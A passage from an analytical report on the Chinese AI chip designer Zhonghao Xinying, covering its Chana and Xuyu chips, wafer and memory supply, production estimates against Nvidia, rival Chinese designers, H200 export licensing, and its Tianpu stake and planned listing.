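Zhonghao Xinying had not publicly named its manufacturing partners by November 2025, according to the South China Morning Post article that Nenni reproduces. The launch coverage and interviews of July 2026 do not name them either. Filings by its shareholders, or a prospectus if the company lists, may contain more information.

If EastMoney is right about Chana's 12 nm process, either TSMC or SMIC could have made the chip, since both offered processes of that class in 2023. Yang told the Securities Times that Chana already consists of chiplets and that its package is more complex than those of comparable products.

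The company says Xuyu is made in China but names neither the foundry nor the process. 金融界 reports that performance tripled without a marked rise in power consumption, which suggests, but does not confirm, a newer process than Chana's. If the report is right, Chana draws nearly as much as Xuyu's 600 watts for a third of the performance. Tripling efficiency through architecture alone would be remarkable, and a move from 12 nm to 7 nm would explain a good part of the gain. If Xuyu is a 7 nm chip, SMIC is the most likely manufacturer, which would put the company in competition with Huawei for wafers.

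Xuyu's memory is a bigger unknown. CXMT was making very little high-bandwidth memory in early 2026, so the first Xuyu chips probably contain either foreign stacks from before the controls or a slower type such as LPDDR. Foreign stacks would limit how many chips the company can make. LPDDR would be easier to buy but would slow decoding, including in the long conversations for which Yang recommends the chip.

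Yang named stable volume production at advanced nodes, with on-time delivery, as one of the industry's two main tests, along with software.

### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit performance, using Nvidia's H100 as the unit. Its median estimate is that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends, equal to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within the estimate's uncertainty range. The difference per chip is also growing. At 4-bit precision, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach 17.5 in 2027.

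Other estimates look very different, mostly because they count different things.

| Source | What it counts | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Ascend 910Cs in 2026 with CXMT's memory only | 250,000–300,000 chips |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if memory were unlimited | over 5 million chips |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends in 2026, all sources of memory | 1.5 million chips, under 4% of Nvidia's computing power |
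| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends in 2026, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Ascends in 2028, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | about 1% of Nvidia's computing power |
| IDC, cited by Enflame | AI cards from all Chinese firms sold in China in 2025 | about 1.6 million cards |

Most of the difference between 300,000 and 1.5 million chips comes from memory. Of Epoch AI's 1.5 million chips, 750,000 use slower memory, 430,000 use high-bandwidth memory from the old stockpile or smuggled in 2025, and 80,000 use high-bandwidth memory smuggled in 2026. Only 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, close to what Patel and colleagues predicted. The smuggling figures are speculative, since Epoch AI derives them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

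IDC's figure is high because it includes every Chinese designer and counts a small card for running models the same as a large training chip. Epoch AI assumes Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power China produces, which would put the country's total at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in 2026, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. The US total is larger than Nvidia's because Google, Amazon and AMD also have their own chips.

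Better chip design could narrow the gap, but not nearly enough to close it. If every Chinese chip improved by the factor of 1.5 that Yang attributes to Xuyu's architecture, the 5% would rise to about 7%. By the same measure, one Xuyu is worth 0.9 of an H100, so Zhonghao Xinying would have to sell about 250,000 of them to match 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output. In the worked example, the total for all Chinese designers is only slightly higher than that.

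Design should matter more as memory becomes less scarce. Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia and chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory into two factors. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for a total gap of nearly 200 times. For 2028 Epoch expects factors of 11 and 9, or about 100 times in total. Computing power per gigabyte would then be almost as large a problem as memory supply, which gives Yang's case some support. However, much of the ninefold difference comes from TSMC's processes and packaging, which a chip architect in Hangzhou can do little to change.

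Even under very optimistic assumptions, Huawei would remain far behind Nvidia. If it smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of high-bandwidth memory in 2028, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would reach about 11% of Nvidia's output. If Chinese memory makers instead expanded faster than analysts expect until 2030, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

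All these estimates concern production, but Chinese developers also use foreign chips. Nvidia supplied 55% of the AI cards sold in China in 2025, according to IDC. Chinese companies also rent computing power abroad. Patel and colleagues report that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses Nvidia's Blackwell chips through Oracle and Google, and trained its Seed models in the United States. The gap in available computing power is therefore much smaller than the gap in production. But renting does not suit all work equally, because China does not let large volumes of its data leave the country. The US government could also end the arrangement at any time.

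## How it compares with Huawei, Cambricon, Biren and Moore Threads

Zhonghao Xinying competes with about ten other chip designers, most of them larger, for China's scarce wafers and memory. Its architecture helps only if the company can also pay for factory capacity in advance and find repeat customers.

### The firms side by side

Huawei is a very large telecoms and electronics group that also designs Ascend chips. Cambricon and Enflame make specialised AI chips, as Zhonghao Xinying does, while Biren, MetaX and Moore Threads make GPUs. Kunlunxin and T-Head are the chip businesses of the internet companies Baidu and Alibaba.

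The 2025 revenues in the table come from Enflame's April 2026 filing to the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and Patel and colleagues estimated the number of Ascend chips. A dash marks a missing company figure.

| Firm | Recent chip | 8-bit peak (TOPS) | Memory | Latest annual sales | Added to Entity List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhonghao Xinying | Xuyu | 1,792 | not disclosed | 598 million yuan (2024) | none found |
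| Huawei | Ascend 950 | about 1,000 | 1.6 or 4 TB/s | about 805,000 Ascends (2025) | May 2019 |
| Cambricon | Siyuan 590 | – | – | 6,497 million yuan (2025) | December 2022 |
| Moore Threads | MTT S5000 | – | – | 1,506 million yuan (2025) | October 2023 |
| Biren | BR166 | – | – | 1,035 million yuan (2025) | October 2023 |
| MetaX | Xiyun C600 | – | – | 1,644 million yuan (2025) | none found |
| Enflame | L600 | not disclosed | not disclosed | 990 million yuan, 66,000 cards (2025) | none found |
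| Kunlunxin | P800 | – | – | not disclosed | none found |
| T-Head | Zhenwu M890 | – | – | not disclosed | none found |

The gaps are typical of the industry. When the exchange asked Enflame to compare its products with competitors', the company listed the speed, memory and power of Nvidia's and AMD's chips but wrote only that its own two cards were at a leading level in China.

On paper, one Xuyu is 1.8 times as fast as an Ascend 950, but Huawei relies on linking very large numbers of chips. Its Atlas 950 system is designed for up to 8,192 Ascends, which would give about 8.2 million TOPS, compared with 3.7 million for a full block of 2,048 Xuyus. *From Single Cards to Full Systems* (Chen, 2026) reports that Huawei showed 1,024 of the cards at the July conference in Shanghai where Xuyu was on display. T-Head showed a cabinet of 128 chips there, which Alibaba's cloud business already rents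 to customers, and MetaX and ZTE launched large systems of their own. Selling whole clusters therefore does little to distinguish Zhonghao Xinying from its competitors.

Cambricon is the clearest commercial success among the independent designers. Its 2025 revenue was larger than the combined revenue of Moore Threads, MetaX, Biren, Enflame and the GPU maker Iluvatar. It made a profit of 2.06 billion yuan, while MetaX, Biren, Enflame and Iluvatar all made losses. Cambricon's results give some support to Yang's view that a Chinese company can do well with a specialised design, and they show that a company can grow quickly while on the Entity List.

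### What the 2023 listing did to Biren and Moore Threads

Chip designers that are not on the Entity List can still have a foreign foundry make chips below the performance thresholds. The Commerce Department closed this option to Biren and Moore Threads by attaching a stricter rule to their listings, which requires foundries that use American technology to get a licence to make practically anything for them.

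The damage from the listing is hard to see in Moore Threads' and Biren's sales. MetaX and Iluvatar also make GPUs, sell mostly to the same kinds of customer and were not among the companies added in October 2023. Their 2025 revenues were 1,644 million and 1,034 million yuan, against 1,506 million for Moore Threads and 1,035 million for Biren. The comparison is weak because it covers only four companies, and Biren might have been well ahead by now without the listing. But all four want to sell chips above the export-control thresholds, and every Chinese designer, listed or not, depends on Chinese factories to make those.

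Being on the US Entity List did not keep investors away either. Moore Threads raised about 8 billion yuan on the Shanghai exchange in December 2025, and Biren raised HK$5.6 billion in Hong Kong the following month. So being added to the list would probably hurt Zhonghao Xinying less than it would have in 2022, when TSMC was still a realistic supplier for Chinese AI chips. It would do the most harm if Chana, or some part of a Taize server, still comes from abroad.

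### Who gets SMIC's wafers

SMIC does not publish how it divides its advanced capacity among customers, so outsiders have to estimate it. Patel and colleagues calculated in September 2025 that Huawei would need at most 20,000 of SMIC's 45,000 advanced wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies a month. The share going to Ascends was fairly low, because small phone processors are a better business for SMIC. Many of those processors are also Huawei's, so Huawei gets capacity ahead of the other AI chip designers for both its phone processors and its Ascends.

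Patel and colleagues also cited reports that Huawei's own new factories could together produce more than SMIC in 2026. They expected this to free SMIC's production lines for other companies, probably including Cambricon. Any relief had not reached every company by April 2026, when Enflame was still describing capacity as tight.

Zhonghao Xinying would need very few wafers. If Xuyu has two dies of 400 square millimetres, like the Ascend 950, and SMIC makes them with the yields in the earlier example, one wafer would give enough dies for 25 chips, of which 20 would survive packaging. Ten thousand Xuyus a year would take 500 wafers, or about 42 a month, roughly 0.1% of SMIC's advanced capacity. SMIC could easily fit this in, but it has little reason to put such a small order ahead of Huawei's or Cambricon's.

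A small chip designer can improve its chances of securing supply by paying early. Enflame told the exchange that it orders ahead, keeps stocks of critical parts and has reserved some capacity with Chinese suppliers for its next chips. It also said a shortage of money was one of the main limits on its growth, partly because foundries require deposits. Enflame's 2025 revenue was two-thirds higher than Zhonghao Xinying's 2024 revenue, so Zhonghao Xinying presumably finds those deposits at least as hard to pay.

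Cambricon and T-Head are already testing CXMT's newest high-bandwidth memory, but there are no reports that Zhonghao Xinying is a CXMT customer.

### Two kinds of buyer

Internet companies accounted for 53% of China's 378 billion yuan market for AI cards in 2025, according to estimates by the consultancy CIC in Enflame's filing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent make up most of that demand. They usually buy bare cards for data centres they build themselves, and test a new supplier for a long time before ordering in quantity. Once they have adapted their software to a chip, they are slow to switch. Few Chinese designers have become large suppliers to them. Enflame did so through Tencent, and T-Head has Alibaba as its parent.

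Phone carriers, government bodies, state-owned companies and local computing centres account for most of the other 47%. They want complete systems with local support, and about 70% of their demand is for running models. They buy project by project, depending on policy and budgets, and reorder much less often than internet companies do.

All of Zhonghao Xinying's named customers are outside the internet sector. That could explain why its revenue fell sharply in the first half of 2025, since the end of one or two projects could cause such a fall. The fall could also mean that buyers tried Chana and did not order again.

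The company has not said how many chips it sells, but its revenue gives a rough idea. Dividing CIC's estimate of the market's value by the roughly 4 million cards counted by the research firm IDC gives an average price of about 95,000 yuan per AI card in China in 2025. Enflame took in only 15,000 yuan per card. At those two prices, Zhonghao Xinying's 2024 revenue corresponds to between 6,000 and 40,000 chips. Some of that revenue was for servers and networking, so the true number is probably towards the lower end.

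Carriers and government buyers are a natural market for a company that promises a wholly Chinese product, because many of them have to replace foreign technology. Yang said in Shanghai that Xuyu meets all the domestic-sourcing requirements of government and corporate buyers, according to 金融界. But a supplier that Enflame calls only "Company A" dominates this part of the market. Enflame describes it as having a long list of government and corporate customers, its own hardware and software, and the capacity to deliver in bulk, which fits Huawei. Enflame puts itself and the remaining designers in a second tier.

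That still leaves room for a small company. The broker Bernstein expects carriers and large state-owned companies to raise their spending on computing from $33 billion in 2025 to $66 billion in 2028. Half a percent of the 2025 figure is about 1.2 billion yuan, twice Zhonghao Xinying's 2024 revenue, although not all of that spending is on accelerators.

Zhonghao Xinying's TPU design sets it apart less in China than its publicity suggests. Huawei, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Enflame all sell specialised chips, and Enflame says such chips make up 57% of the Chinese market by value, compared with 14% abroad. The 57% looks too high, because IDC attributes 55% of the cards sold in China to Nvidia alone, and Nvidia's GPUs are unlikely to be cheaper than the average card. Even so, Chinese buyers who want an alternative to GPUs can choose from several larger suppliers.

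Enflame also shows the risk of specialisation. In 2023 it wrote down its second-generation chips by 126 million yuan because it had designed them for older kinds of AI model. After ChatGPT's success, customers wanted chips for transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, and the old design had too little memory and computing power for them. A TPU is safer than a more narrowly specialised chip because its systolic array can multiply the matrices of almost any model, but its designers must still fix the balance of computing power and memory years before customers buy it.

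### Nvidia's licences and Beijing's response

Demand for Chinese chips also depends on how many Nvidia chips the US and Chinese governments allow into China. Nvidia designed the H20 to stay within the 2023 US rules. It reaches 148 TFLOPS with 16-bit numbers, which gives it a total processing performance of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which the rules would restrict a chip of its density. Its memory delivers 4 terabytes a second, more than the H100's, so the H20 suits decode much better than prefill.

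The US government began requiring licences for the H20 in April 2025 and said in July that it would grant them. Patel and colleagues recount that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to China's exports of rare earths. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

The same thing happened in 2026 with the much faster H200, whose peak performance is slightly higher than Xuyu's. President Trump said in late 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January the US government began reviewing applications one by one. It also collected a 25% tariff by having the Taiwanese-made chips pass through the United States. The head of the Bureau of Industry and Security pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

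Beijing moved more slowly. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible in July. The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that China granted case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

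Nvidia stopped shipping licensed chips to China in November. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors on 17 November that it had sold $2.4 billion of them in the quarter to 25 October but had left further sales out of its forecast. She gave no reason for the halt and did not say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), carrying a Reuters report. The US government had issued new export rules the day before her announcement, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

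Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, while several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. The 600,000 figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold them all in that quarter, the average price would have been only $4,000, a small fraction of what an H200 sells for. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales, or the figure is too high.

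If the number is right, those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power of all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. China could relieve much of its shortage by letting them in. It has not done so, which suggests that Beijing places a high priority on preserving demand for domestic chips, even though this hurts its own AI developers.

Zhonghao Xinying benefits from this policy mostly indirectly. H200s would have gone largely to internet companies, which are not among its known customers, and many of the carriers and government bodies had to buy Chinese chips anyway. Internet companies that cannot get Nvidia's chips will order more from Huawei, Cambricon and Enflame. Those orders may leave some smaller projects to other suppliers, but they also make wafers and memory harder to get.

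### Tianpu and the stock-market listing

Zhonghao Xinying needs money for wafers and its next chip, and it lost money in the first half of 2025, the last period with reported results. Since then, most of the public information about its finances has come from Ningbo Tianpu, a listed maker of rubber and plastic hoses and seals, mainly for petrol cars. In August 2025 Zhonghao Xinying agreed to buy about 11% of Tianpu, as part of a larger deal that gave Yang control of it. In a July 2026 filing, Tianpu described Zhonghao Xinying as acting in concert with the controlling shareholder.

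Investors have treated Tianpu as a way to bet on AI chips. Its shares rose 177% between 22 August 2025 and mid-November 2026, including 55% in a single week, and traded at 12 times the company's book value, compared with an industry average of 2.5. But Tianpu's revenue fell 8% from a year earlier to 212 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, and it lost 16 million yuan, according to its 18 November filing. China's securities regulator is investigating Tianpu over suspected major omissions in an announcement about unusual trading in its shares.

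Investors speculate that Zhonghao Xinying will move its chip business into Tianpu to become listed without its own offering. Tianpu has denied this many times. It says that it has no AI staff and no plans for an AI business, and that Zhonghao Xinying does not intend to transfer assets to it. Zhonghao Xinying has no plan to list through Tianpu within 36 months, according to 每日经济新闻's *天普股份：未来36个月内，中昊芯英不存在通过上市公司借壳上市的计划或安排* (2026). The companies could still change their plans later, but doing so during a regulator's investigation would be awkward.

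Zhonghao Xinying is instead preparing its own offering. In July 2026 it finished converting from a limited company to a joint-stock company, which Chinese law requires before a listing. On 18 November Tianpu reported that preparations were progressing steadily but did not mention an application to an exchange.

This makes it very hard for Zhonghao Xinying to meet its investors' deadline, reported by TrendForce, to list by the end of 2026 or buy back shares. Moore Threads, which had an unusually quick review, needed about five months from application to its first day of trading. Enflame took about two months just to answer the Shanghai exchange's first questions. With less than four weeks left, Zhonghao Xinying would almost certainly need an extension.

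Its investors may well grant one, since they would probably get more from a listing in 2027 than from a buyback by a company that was recently losing money. If they insisted on repayment, the buyback would use up cash the company needs for wafer deposits. The buyback amount is not public.
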